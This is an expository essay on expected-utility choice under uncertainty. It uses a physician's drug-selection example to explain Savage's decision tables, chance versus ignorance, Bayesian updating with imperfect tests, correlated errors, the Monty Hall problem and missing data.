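# Expected-utility choice with a known causal model and uncertain data

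## The decision problem and what the agent knows

Expected-utility choice is a rule for acting under uncertainty. The agent gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is. For each action, she multiplies each outcome's number by the probability of that outcome if she takes the action, then adds up the results. She takes the action with the highest total. Frank Ramsey sketched a theory behind the rule in 1926, without a full proof, and Leonard Savage published the best-known version in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats it as the orthodox account of how a rational agent should choose.

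In the simplest kind of uncertainty, an agent fully understands how her actions work, how good each result would be and what ethics requires of her, but she doesn't know the facts of her case because her data are missing, noisy or incomplete. For example, a doctor may know what every drug does to every type of patient but not be sure which type she is treating. The agent has to infer the hidden facts from her data, predict the results of each action from those facts, and then choose.

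### The drug example

The philosopher Frank Jackson published the classic case in 1991, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes it at length. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a skin complaint that bothers him but doesn't endanger him. Drug A will very likely relieve it without clearing it up. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, and Jill has no way to tell which is which. The case distinguishes what Jill ought to do given the facts from what she ought to do given her evidence. Given her evidence, she should prescribe A, even though it is the only drug she knows is not the best.

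The encyclopedia entry assigns a utility of 100 to a full cure, 90 to a partial cure and −100 to death, and makes B and C equally likely to be the cure. A few changes turn this into a case with a causal model and data. Drug A now always produces a partial cure. Every patient carries variant 1 or variant 2 of a gene. B cures patients with variant 1 and kills those with variant 2, and C does the reverse. Each variant has a prior probability (its probability before any data come in) of 0.5. Jill also gets a test, which she does not have in Jackson's version. It identifies the variant correctly 90% of the time, whichever variant the patient carries, and errors in repeated tests are independent.

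| Part of the problem | Meaning | In the drug example |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | What the agent can do | Prescribe A, B or C |
| Hidden state | Facts that matter to the outcome and that she does not observe directly | John's gene variant |
| Data | What she observes | The test result |
| Mechanisms | Rules that give each variable's value, or the probabilities of its values, from its direct causes | How drug and variant settle the outcome; how the variant affects the test result |
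| Outcomes | What may happen as a result | Full cure, partial cure, death |
| Utilities | Numbers for how good the outcomes are | 100, 90, −100 |
| Ethical principle | The rule that turns what is valuable about outcomes and acts into a verdict on what ought to be done | Do what is best for John |

The causal model consists of the mechanisms, joined into a graph that shows which variable directly affects which. Here the graph has four variables (variant, test result, drug, outcome). Its three arrows run from the variant to the test result, from the variant to the outcome, and from the drug to the outcome.

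The missing arrows matter as much. No arrow runs from drug to variant, because no drug in the example changes John's genes, and none runs from test result to outcome, because a lab report does not by itself affect his health. But Jill does read the result before she prescribes. In an influence diagram, a graph with separate nodes for choices, decision analysts record this by drawing an extra "information arc" from the test result to the drug. Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* defines such an arc as marking what the agent will know when she decides.

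### What "known" demands

Jill knows everything in the table except the hidden state. This is a lot to know, and the demand differs from part to part.

Jill can know a mechanism without being able to predict its result. The outcome mechanism is deterministic, since the drug and variant together settle what happens to John. The test mechanism is random, but Jill knows it completely once she knows the 90% figure. Knowing a mechanism does require that the rule hold when she acts, so "B cures variant 1" must be true of what would happen if Jill prescribed B. A pattern in the records of patients whose doctors chose B for their own reasons might not be enough to establish this.

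Outcomes must be described in enough detail for the decision at hand. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma reports a test from the philosopher James Joyce, by which a description is incomplete if the agent would prefer the outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it. "Full cure" fails this test if some full cures leave a scar and Jill cares about scars. Meeting the test strictly would make any real decision problem enormous, so agents work with coarser versions. Joyce considers this rational provided the agent has good reason to think the coarse problem and the full one have the same solution.

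Jill must also know the complete list of possible hidden states, though not which one is actual. Only John's health is at stake in this case, so three numbers can represent everything that matters under the ethical principle. They might not be enough for a principle that forbade imposing certain risks on patients, whatever the benefit.

### Degrees of belief and a scale of value

The 0.5 is Jill's degree of belief that John carries variant 1, although he either carries it or doesn't. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, defends this "personalistic" reading of probability against an "objectivistic" one, on which it makes no sense to assign a probability to the truth of a proposition. Someone who held the objectivistic view could state the test's error rate but not the probability that John has variant 1, and so could not calculate which drug is the most promising.

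Choices can reveal a degree of belief. If Jill is indifferent between winning a prize if John has variant 1 and winning the same prize if he has variant 2, she considers the two variants equally probable. Savage thought that two reasonable people with the same information and tastes could still assign different probabilities. Some philosophers would rather use the probability that Jill's evidence supports than the one she holds, and the two can differ when she misjudges her evidence. In the drug example she judges it correctly, and Bayes' rule determines how much her probability of 0.5 should change when the test result arrives.

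The sizes of the gaps between utilities must be meaningful, not just their order. Suppose Jill knew only that a full cure is better than a partial cure and a partial cure is better than death. She could then assign the partial cure either 90 or −50, since both preserve that order. But at even odds drug B averages 0, which is worse than 90 and better than −50, so the choice between A and B would depend on which number she happened to pick.

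Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, gave them meaning through gambles. Set a full cure at 100 and death at −100, and ask what chance $p$ of a full cure, with death otherwise, would be exactly as good as a certain partial cure. The gamble's expected utility is

$$100p - 100(1-p) = 200p - 100,$$

and this equals 90 when $p = 0.95$. So the figure of 90 amounts to a claim that a sure partial cure is no better than a gamble with a 5% chance of killing the patient. For a skin complaint that is wildly reckless. If Jill would insist on a 99.99% chance of the cure before calling the two equal, and the cures kept their 100 and 90, death would have to sit at −99,900. The −100 makes for easy arithmetic, and nobody should take it as an estimate of how bad John's death would be.

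The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Replacing each utility $u$ with $u' = au + b$, where $a$ is positive, doesn't change the ranking of actions by expected utility. For example, adding 100 to each utility and dividing by 200 makes the full cure 1, the partial cure 0.95 and death 0. A utility of 0 therefore doesn't mean "neutral", and the values 100 and −100 don't imply that a full cure is as good as death is bad. Nor can we use these utilities to compare people, for instance to judge whether John's 90 is worth more than another patient's 90.

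### Savage's table

Savage gave decision problems the form that most later writers use. A state is a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that attaches a consequence to each state. His own example is an omelet: five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook must decide whether to break a sixth, which may be rotten, into the bowl, to break it into a saucer first, or to throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and ruins the other five if it isn't. With acts as rows and states as columns, the drug example looks like this:

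| | Variant 1 | Variant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Partial cure (90) | Partial cure (90) |
| Drug B | Full cure (100) | Death (−100) |
| Drug C | Death (−100) | Full cure (100) |

Because the model is known and deterministic, Jill can fill in every cell. For example, she finds the entry for drug B and variant 2 by setting the drug and variant to those values and applying the outcome rule. She is uncertain only about which column she is in.

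The causal model rules out most of the states the agent would otherwise have to consider. Heckerman and Shachter point out that a state, in Savage's sense, amounts to a complete mapping from acts to consequences. For a smoker who is deciding whether to quit and cares only about getting lung cancer, there are four possible states: cancer either way, cancer neither way, cancer only if she continues, and cancer only if she quits. She can never observe which one is true, since she can't both quit and continue. They note that, in general, a problem with $c$ consequences and $a$ acts has up to $c^a$ such states. Three drugs and three outcomes give $3^3 = 27$ ways John might respond. The causal model rules out 25 of them, and each of the remaining two corresponds to one variant of the gene.

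The table does not yet include the test result. Savage's approach is to treat a whole plan as a single act ("look before you leap", in his phrase) and include whatever the plan depends on in the state. This works for chancy mechanisms too, because Judea Pearl's causal models represent them as deterministic rules with a random disturbance as an additional input. For the test, that input is whether it errs this time. The rows of the table are now plans, and there are four columns: variant 1 with a correct result, variant 1 with a wrong one, and the same two for variant 2, with probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.05. The plan "Give B on result 1 and C on result 2" yields a full cure in both columns where the test is right and death in both where it is wrong. With three drugs and two possible results there are nine such plans, and the model gives the outcomes for all of them.

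Savage conceded that planning an entire life in advance against every possible state is "utterly ridiculous", and that people can't plan even a picnic this way. Instead, they isolate a simplified problem, a "small world", and plan ahead within it. He had no general rule for choosing the small world.

### Other ways of not knowing

State uncertainty is doubt about which column is the true one. Decision theorists distinguish it from several other kinds of uncertainty, and small changes to Jill's case produce each of the others.

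Suppose John's file shows that he has variant 1, but someone has mixed up the leaflets for B and C, so Jill doesn't know which of the two cures it. This is option uncertainty, where she knows the state but not what an act does in it. Jackson's original story could involve either state or option uncertainty, since he never says why Jill can't tell the drugs apart. Savage handled option uncertainty by adding more states. A cook who doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet can split each state in two, one for each answer, and Jill can do the same with the leaflets. Her calculation then looks the same as before, but a gene test would no longer help her, while a pharmacology handbook would tell her which drug cures variant 1. The added states also need probabilities. Jill might have statistics on how common each variant is but may have little evidence about the leaflet mix-up,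 so adding states can replace one uncertainty with another that is harder to quantify.

In another version, Jill knows the variant and the drugs, and knows that A will leave a faint mark on John's cheek. She is unsure how much a faint mark matters, and so whether to assign the partial cure a value of 90 or 40. This is usually called ethical uncertainty, where "ethical" broadly covers anything the agent cares about. Doubt about whether the mark will fade would be factual and could go into the state, but doubt about value that remains once all the facts are known is harder to handle.

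Uncertainty about the state space is worse. Jill suspects there may be a third variant that no one has described, in which B and C both kill. She can add a column labeled "something else", but she has no consequences to write in it and no basis for its probability. Expected utility ranks her acts only relative to her table, which she has reason to think is incomplete.

Even when an agent is uncertain only about the state, her probabilities can rest on more or less evidence. Jill might have a registry of thousands of similar patients, half of them with each variant. Or she might have no information about the variants and assign each a probability of 0.5 only because she has to assign something. The expected-utility calculation is the same in both cases, but whether it should be is disputed. The drug example assumes that Jill has the registry.

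Finally, the agent may be unsure of the causal structure itself. She then assigns a probability to each candidate model, calculates each action's expected utility in each model, and averages the results using those probabilities. *Choosing with unknown causal information* (2019) proves, for finite and bounded problems, that an agent whose preferences satisfy Savage's axioms chooses as if she did this. In *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, Kaptein (2025) gives the example of an agency that sees trained workers finding more jobs. The agency is 60% confident that the training is the cause, and gives a 40% probability to good job prospects leading people to train, in which case expanding the programme would achieve nothing. When the model is known, one graph has all the probability, so Jill doesn't need to average over models and averages only over the variant.

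## Choice with full information, and choice when only the mechanism is chancy

If Jill knows that John carries variant 1, only the first column of her table applies. Drug A gives a partial cure (90), B a full cure (100) and C death (−100), so she prescribes B. Thoma treats this as the special case in which maximizing expected utility reduces to maximizing utility. She adds that we are always somewhat uncertain about what our actions will lead to, so the case is mostly useful as a baseline.

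Only the order of the utilities matters here. Jill could replace 100, 90 and −100 with 3, 2 and 1, or with a million, 0.1 and 0, and B would still have the highest utility. In general, if $f$ is any strictly increasing function, then $f(u(B)) > f(u(A))$ exactly when $u(B) > u(A)$, so applying $f$ to every utility can't change the choice. This allows far more than the $au + b$ rescalings that preserve rankings by expected utility. Jill doesn't even need the whole order. She only needs to know that a full cure is the best of the three outcomes, not how a partial cure compares with death.

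According to the economist David Friedman's *In Defense of Cardinal Utility*, Hicks built on an idea of Pareto's early in the twentieth century to show that a preference ordering could do everything economists were then doing with numerical utilities. About ten years later, von Neumann and Morgenstern found that an ordering alone couldn't model choice under uncertainty.

Jill has used no probabilities, and she has no reason to pay for the gene test. If the result came back as variant 2, she would know the test was wrong and prescribe B anyway. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, prove a general result of this kind. In their example, a system recommends a calorie intake using the step count from a fitness tracker. Knowing the user's true physical activity would improve the recommendation. An estimate of walking distance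 based only on the step count would not, because the system already has the step count. Jill's test result is like the walking distance estimate, because it bears on John's outcome only through his variant, which she already knows. This follows from the arrows in the graph, so it holds regardless of the test's accuracy or the utilities.

### A drug that sometimes kills

Now suppose that the drug that matches the patient's variant cures with probability 0.97 and kills with probability 0.03. The other drug always kills, and A still always gives a partial cure. Jill knows all this, and she knows that John has variant 1. Decision theorists often reserve the word "risk" for cases like this one, where the agent knows the objective probabilities. Drug B is now worth

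$$0.97 \times 100 + 0.03 \times (-100) = 94,$$

against 90 for A and −100 for C. She still prescribes B, but its lead over A has shrunk from 10 to 4.

This time the sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. Call the utility of a partial cure $v$. Drug A is worth $v$ for certain, so Jill should prescribe B if $v$ is below 94 and A if it is above. She ranks the outcomes in the same order at $v = 93$ and $v = 95$, but makes different choices. The choice also changes if $v$ stays at 90 and the utility of death falls below about −233, because B is then worth less than 90. With death at −99,900, the figure that went with a less reckless attitude to John's life, B is worth −2,900, far less than A.

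Drug B is the same kind of gamble that set the partial cure's utility at 90. The break-even chance of a full cure in that gamble was 95%, and B offers 97%, so Jill only needs to compare those two probabilities.

But chance alone doesn't make the sizes of the utilities matter. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, consider a patient who either recovers or doesn't. The doctor should choose the option with the higher probability of recovery, and all she needs to know about utilities is that recovery is better. Likewise, if the pharmacy ran out of A, Jill could choose between B and C by their probability of a cure, knowing only that a cure is better than death. She needs the sizes when A is available because it offers an outcome in between.

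When the mechanism is chancy, a good choice can also have a bad result. With full information and a deterministic mechanism, Jill should prescribe the drug that will in fact do best. In the chancy case, if she treats a thousand patients like John with B, about thirty patients whom A would have relieved will die. Given her utilities, she made no mistake in prescribing B to any of them, and further tests of the gene would not have saved anyone.

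### Rewriting chance as a hidden variable

The 3% can be moved out of the mechanism. Add a variable for whether John tolerates the drug that matches his variant, and let the outcome depend on the drug, the variant and this new variable. With variant 1 known, the table is:

| | Tolerant (0.97) | Intolerant (0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Partial cure (90) | Partial cure (90) |
| Drug B | Full cure (100) | Death (−100) |
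| Drug C | Death (−100) | Death (−100) |

Every cell again contains a single outcome, and Jill is uncertain only about the column. B is still worth 94.

Pearl treats every chancy mechanism this way, as with the test's errors earlier. Heckerman and Shachter construct the hidden variable explicitly. Their "mapping variable" has one value for each way in which an effect might depend on its causes. If a patient either takes a treatment or doesn't, and is either cured or not, there are four values: helped, hurt, always cured and never cured. The patient's value and whether he takes the treatment together determine whether he is cured. An influence diagram is in "canonical form" when everything downstream of the agent's decisions is deterministic. Heckerman and Shachter show how to put any diagram into this form by adding a mapping variable for each variable that the decisions can affect. Mapping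 variables must not respond to the decisions. For example, Jill's prescription determines whether John's intolerance matters, but doesn't affect whether he is intolerant. Balke and Pearl (1994), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, call the same device a "response-function variable".

In general there is more than one way to do the rewriting. A trial of a treatment gives two numbers, the recovery rates with and without it, but it takes three to fix the probabilities of the four patient types. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, give the example of a trial in which 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. These results are consistent with the drug doing nothing to anyone, and also with it saving 10% of patients and killing a different 10%.

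Expected utility doesn't depend on which story is right, as long as the utilities depend only on what actually happens to the patient. It uses the probability of each outcome under each action, and Beckers (2025) notes in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* that every rewriting of this kind leaves those probabilities unchanged.

Whether the added variable corresponds to anything real is a separate question. Pearl prefers what he calls Laplace's "quasi-deterministic" conception of causality, in which probabilities reflect our ignorance of details that determine the result. Beckers argues that such details don't always exist, even in a world that is fundamentally deterministic. Suppose the finest possible description of a system contains a factor with three values, each of which produces a different result. A coarser description records only whether the factor has its first value. If it doesn't,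 either of two results may follow. To restore determinism, we would need a second variable that distinguishes those two cases. But Beckers requires that the variables in a causal model can be set independently, so the second variable would also have to take different values when the factor has its first value. That would divide the first value into finer cases, though we assumed the original description was already as fine as possible. For a single choice, Jill can treat the tolerance variable as bookkeeping and leave open whether it is real.

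### Which uncertainty data can reduce

Chance and ignorance can enter an expected-utility calculation in the same way. One doctor knows that her patient has variant 1, and her drugs have the chancy effects shown in the table above. Another doctor's drugs work without any element of chance, but she is only 97% sure that her patient has variant 1. B is worth 94 and A is worth 90 to both doctors, so both prescribe B. C is worth −100 to the first and −94 to the second, but this doesn't change either choice.

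With a perfect gene test, the second doctor would learn which drug cures her patient and could expect 100 instead of 94, while the first would learn nothing new. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) propose measuring uncertainty by the loss an agent expects even from her best action. They call it reducible to the extent that new data would be expected to lower that loss. Both doctors expect a loss of 6 relative to a certain full cure, and the gene test would remove all of that loss for the second doctor but none for the first.

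Chance is usually called "aleatory" uncertainty, and ignorance "epistemic" uncertainty. The boundary between them depends on the model. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if she doesn't. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, agree that neither notion is absolute. Suppose a pharmacologist discovers that the 3% who die are the patients who lack some enzyme, and that a blood test can detect this. The uncertainty that Jill's model treated as chance is now ignorance. Jill can give A to the patients who lack the enzyme and B to the rest, which is worth $0.97 \times 100 + 0.03 \times 90 = 99.7$ on average. Heckerman and Shachter make a similar point about their smoker. She can't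 observe which state she is in, but a test of how susceptible her lung tissue is to smoke would be evidence about it.

A richer model won't always help. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives radioactive decay as a case where the randomness comes from physical law, so no added detail can remove it. Even if an early death from drug B does have a cause, Jill can't use it unless she can find out about it before she prescribes.

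Almost any amount of data can fail to reduce ignorance if it is the wrong data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, imagines a hidden fair coin and two places to make observations. Observations at the first place are random and unrelated to the coin, while an observation at the second shows how it landed. An agent who has to predict what she would see at the second place from data gathered at the first will never improve, however much she collects, but one look at the second place would tell her the answer. Jill's registry is like the first place. Another million records would confirm that half of all patients have variant 1 but leave her at 0.5 about John. She needs a sample of John's DNA. So calling an uncertainty "epistemic" doesn't tell an agent that more data will help, because that depends on which data she can get.

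### The case for keeping them apart

Mueller and Pearl think a doctor should care whether a drug does nothing or saves one patient in ten and kills another one in ten. Average survival is the same in both cases. The first drug is useless but safe. The second might be a gamble that someone desperate would want to take, but someone with mild symptoms should avoid it. A rule based only on averages therefore seems to miss something that matters to the patient.

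Mueller and Pearl's main example is a drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, 49% of men survive with the drug and 21% without it, and the figures for women are the same. In a later survey of people who choose for themselves, 70% of men take the drug, and 70% survive among takers and avoiders alike. Assume that a person responds to the drug in the same way whether he chose it or a trial assigned it. Avoiders who survive make up $0.3 \times 0.7 = 21\%$ of all men. In the trial, only 21% of men survive untreated, so none of the takers would have survived without the drug. Similarly, takers who survive make up $0.7 \times 0.7 = 49\%$ of all men, which matches the trial's survival rate with treatment, so the drug would have killed every avoider who lived. It therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%. The survey figures for women are different, and the same reasoning shows that the drug saves 28%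 of them and kills none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, whereas a man has a serious decision to make.

This clever inference uncovers something the trial alone could not, but I don't think it shows that expected utility mishandles chance. Dawid and Senn point out that when a doctor knows only that her patient is a man, treating him raises his probability of survival from 21% to 49%. Any other policy based on the same information means fewer recoveries, and they "find it hard to construe this as ethical". Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, likewise warn that when the outcome is death, the counterfactual approach will in general lead to more deaths.

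The survey does provide data, because a man's own inclination strongly predicts how he will respond to the drug. In this example, men inclined to avoid the drug have a 70% chance of survival without it and none with it, while men inclined to take it have a 70% chance with it and none without it. A doctor who asks each man what he would choose, and conditions on the answer, can use the ordinary rule and save 70% of them. Sarvet and Stensrud make this objection in general form in their 2024 rejoinder to Mueller and Pearl, who had used the survey in only one of the two analyses they compared. When both analyses use the same information, they always agree about whether harm is detectable.

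The disagreement is harder to dissolve if harming a patient is bad in itself, over and above the bad outcome. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study a rule that says to treat only if

$$P(\text{benefit}) > (1 + \lambda)\,P(\text{harm}),$$

where benefit means that the patient would recover only if treated, harm means that he would recover only if untreated, and $\lambda$ measures aversion to harm. With $\lambda = 0$ this is the ordinary rule. With a positive $\lambda$, it can matter a lot whether the uncertainty is chance or ignorance.

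Suppose a treatment raises the recovery rate from 50% to 60%, and $\lambda = 2$. If hidden facts about each patient determine his response, and the treatment harms nobody, then 10% of patients benefit and, under the rule, patients should be treated. If recovery is instead pure chance for every patient, with a probability of 0.6 if treated and 0.5 if not, then the two possible results are independent in Watson and Beckers's semantics. The probability of benefit is therefore $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$ and that of harm is $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.20$. Since 0.30 is less than three times 0.20, patients should not be treated under the rule, even though the treatment improves every patient's chances. Watson and Beckers acknowledge that a $\lambda$ chosen with hidden patient types in mind is too demanding when mechanisms are chancy, and suggest that it could be lowered.

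Critics also object that trials rarely reveal the probability of harm, so the rule is of little use. Watson and Beckers reply that an upper bound is often enough. With recovery rates of 49% with treatment and 21% without it, and $\lambda = 2$, the rule supports treatment if the probability of harm is below 0.14. A trial alone shows only that this probability is at most 0.21. In their example, survey data lower the bound to 0.16, and assuming that treatment never reduces anyone's chance of recovery lowers it to 0.115, so the rule supports treatment.

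None of this arises when Jill chooses between A and B. Because A always gives a partial cure, B makes John worse off than A would have exactly when B kills him, which has probability 0.03 whether the cause is chance or a missing enzyme. Dawid and Senn show that trial data determine the probability of harm only when at least one option has a certain result, which they call "a most unusual state of affairs". When both options are chancy, someone who wants to penalize harm separately has to make assumptions about what produces the chances. But penalizing harm separately changes what she values, so the disagreement is no longer only about how to handle uncertainty.

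Separating chance from ignorance has a more practical benefit when an agent makes the same choice many times. An earthquake forecasting method described in the National Academies Press's *Treatment of Uncertainty* requires analysts to handle the two separately and to show users the uncertainty that comes from ignorance. Suppose Jill has a thousand patients with variant 1. If B kills each of them independently with probability 0.03, she should expect about thirty deaths. If instead B is reliable but there is a 3% probability that the factory swapped the labels on her whole stock of B and C, the expected number of deaths is also thirty, but either nobody dies or everybody does. She should then treat one patient first and wait to see whether he survives. She would learn whether the labels are right, and the expected number of deaths would drop from thirty to 0.03.

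## Inferring the hidden facts from imperfect data

From the registry alone, Jill assigns a probability of 0.5 to John having variant 1, so she sends a sample of his DNA to the lab. The lab reports result 1. How confident should she now be that he has variant 1?

### Bayes' rule

By definition, the probability of a hypothesis $H$ given data $E$ is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of the data:

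$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \text{ and } E)}{P(E)}.$$

The same definition with $H$ and $E$ swapped gives $P(H \text{ and } E) = P(E \mid H)\,P(H)$. Substituting this into the numerator gives Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the clergyman Thomas Bayes:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

The term $P(E \mid H)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. For result 1, it is 0.9 if John has variant 1 and 0.1 if he has variant 2. The overall probability of result 1 is therefore $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, and Jill's posterior for variant 1 is $0.45/0.5 = 0.9$.

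The arithmetic is easier with odds. Dividing the rule for variant 1 by the rule for variant 2 makes $P(E)$ cancel:

$$\frac{P(\text{variant 1} \mid E)}{P(\text{variant 2} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{variant 1})}{P(\text{variant 2})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{variant 1})}{P(E \mid \text{variant 2})}.$$

The last fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Jill starts at odds of 1 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is $0.9/0.1 = 9$, so she ends at odds of 9 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.9.

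Her posterior matches the accuracy of the test only because her prior was even. If one patient in five had variant 1, she would start with odds of 1 to 4 and end with odds of 9 to 4, a probability of about 0.69. A colleague with a different prior would still have to multiply the prior odds by 9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) points out that people who disagree about a hypothesis's probability can often agree on the likelihoods, for example because they know the test's error rate.

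If a second test also gives result 1, Jill multiplies the odds by 9 again and reaches 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.988. If it gives result 2, she multiplies the odds by 1/9 and returns to a probability of 0.5. In general, $a$ results of 1 and $b$ results of 2 give odds of $9^{a-b}$ to 1, so three results of 1 and one of 2 give the same odds as two results of 1 and none of 2.

Multiplying likelihoods like this requires the results to be independent given the variant, meaning that someone who already knew the variant would learn nothing about one result from seeing the other. The results aren't independent when the variant is unknown. After one result of 1, Jill should expect another with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, up from 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* says that the outcomes of distinct experiments will "usually" meet the requirement,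 but Jill should still check it.

### Errors that tests share

Suppose the lab runs both tests on one sample, and only a contaminated sample makes the test go wrong. Then both results are right or both are wrong. Two results of 1 have a probability of 0.9 if John has variant 1 and 0.1 if he has variant 2. The likelihood ratio is 9, as it was for a single test, so the second result adds no information about which variant he has. The causal graph now includes the condition of the sample as a variable, with arrows to both results.

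Often Jill won't know whether the lab reused a sample. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that it used one sample for every test and a 90% chance that it used a new one each time. For $n$ tests that all give result 1, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.9^n}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1^n}.$$

| Tests, all with result 1 | Odds on variant 1 if errors are independent | Odds with a 10% chance of a single sample |
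|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | 43 to 1 |
| 3 | 729 to 1 | 68 to 1 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 40 to 1 |
| 20 | $10^{19}$ to 1 | 20 to 1 |

A small doubt about the lab's procedure nearly halves the value of two agreeing tests and makes ten agreeing tests worth less than three. If the lab used a separate sample for each test, the chance of no errors in twenty tests is only about 12%. Twenty agreeing results are therefore strong evidence that the lab used a single sample, in which case they are worth no more than one result.

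### Monty Hall and selected data

Data can also mislead when someone chooses which data the agent sees. The standard example is the Monty Hall problem, which Marilyn vos Savant made famous in a magazine column in 1990. A car is behind one of three doors, with probability 1/3 for each, and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and offers her door 2 instead. Most people think switching makes no difference, because doors 1 and 2 started out equally likely and the goat only rules out door 3.

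Besides learning that the car isn't behind door 3, the contestant has learned that the host opened that door. Fallis and Lewis, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, recommend asking how likely the full evidence is under each hypothesis. Assume that the host never opens the contestant's door or the one with the car, and picks at random if that leaves him a choice. If the car is behind door 1, he opens door 3 with probability 1/2. If it is behind door 2, he has to open door 3 (probability 1), and if it is behind door 3, he can't (probability 0). Because the priors are equal, the posteriors are proportional to these likelihoods. They are 1/3, 2/3 and 0, so switching to door 2 wins two times in three.

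Rosenthal's (2005) *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl* describes a version in which the host slips on a banana peel and accidentally opens door 3, which happens to have a goat behind it. The contestant sees the same goat behind the same door as in the original version, but this accident would reveal a goat whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2. The likelihoods for the car being behind doors 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 1, 1 and 0, and switching wins only half the time.

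*If Monty Hall Falls or Crawls* disputes this, arguing that Rosenthal's wording of the accident makes the problem logically equivalent to the original. The answer is 1/2 only if the accident could have exposed the car. Fallis and Lewis make this explicit in their own variant, where the host opens one of the other two doors at random and so might reveal the car. The likelihoods are then 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and switching again wins half the time.

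Suppose a contestant in the Monty Hall problem picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat. Switching to door 2 then wins with probability $1/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the host opens door 3 when doors 2 and 3 both hide goats. This is 2/3 only when $p = 1/2$. If the host is tired and always opens the lowest-numbered door he can, then $p = 0$ and the car is certainly behind door 2. A popular argument gives 2/3 whatever $p$ is, because door 1 had a 1/3 chance and the host was always going to show a goat. Rosenthal calls this argument "shaky", and the tired host is a counterexample, since he was always going to show a goat too. The probability of winning by switching is never below 1/2, so a contestant who has no idea what $p$ is loses nothing by switching. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* treats this kind of ignorance with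 lower bounds on expectations instead of a single value for $p$.

Jill would have a similar problem if a sales representative for drug B handled the lab results. Suppose he orders two independent tests and shows her a genuine result of 1 if he gets at least one. The probability that he has one to show is 0.99 if John has variant 1 and 0.19 if John has variant 2, so the result favors variant 1 by about 5 to 1, rather than the 9 to 1 of a single test. If he orders ten tests, the ratio falls to about 1.5 to 1, and her probability that John has variant 1 is 0.61.

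In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern call conditioning "naive" when an agent merely rules out the states her observation excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest. They discuss exactly when this works. The observation must be equally probable in every state compatible with it, a condition statisticians call "coarsening at random." The knowing host violates it, since he opens door 3 with probability 1/2 when the car is behind door 1 and probability 1 when it is behind door 2. He couldn't satisfy the condition for both doors by changing his habits. He has to open door 3 when the car is behind door 2, and door 2 when it is behind door 3, so he would have to open both doors every time the car was behind door 1, but he can open only one. The condition is guaranteed to hold only if each state is compatible with exactly one possible observation.

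*Robust Probability Updating* describes the error as "conditioning within the wrong sample space". The remedy is to include the host's or the sales representative's behavior in the model, which can be hard. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a lost soldier, Judy Benjamin, who radios headquarters and hears that *if* she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in a particular part of it. To condition properly, she would need probabilities for everything headquarters might have said in each situation, and nobody works those out in advance.

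### Missing data

The absence of a report is also an observation, but Jill can ignore it if it is equally probable under both variants. For example, if the courier loses one envelope in five regardless of what is inside, the likelihood ratio is 1 and her probability stays at 0.5. Statisticians call such data "missing at random". Grünwald and Halpern describe a process that always satisfies this condition, in which something unrelated to the state of the world picks a sensor and the agent sees what that sensor shows. The courier in effect picks between a sensor that shows the test result and one that shows nothing.

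Now suppose the lab's software loses 40% of reports with result 1 and 10% of reports with result 2. The probability that no report arrives is $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.37$ if John has variant 1 and $0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.13$ if he has variant 2. If no report arrives, Jill should raise her probability for variant 1 from 0.5 to 0.74. A report that does arrive has its usual weight, because the chance of losing it depends only on the result and so cancels when she compares the variants.

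The probability of getting a report doesn't cancel if it depends on the variant. Suppose variant 1 causes fatigue, so that half the patients who have it miss the appointment to give a sample, compared with a fifth of patients with variant 2. If John misses his appointment, Jill's probability for variant 1 should rise to about 0.71. If he attends and the result is 1, his attendance is some evidence of variant 2, so she should multiply the usual odds of 9 to 1 by $0.5/0.8$. This gives odds of about 5.6 to 1 for variant 1, or a posterior of 0.85.

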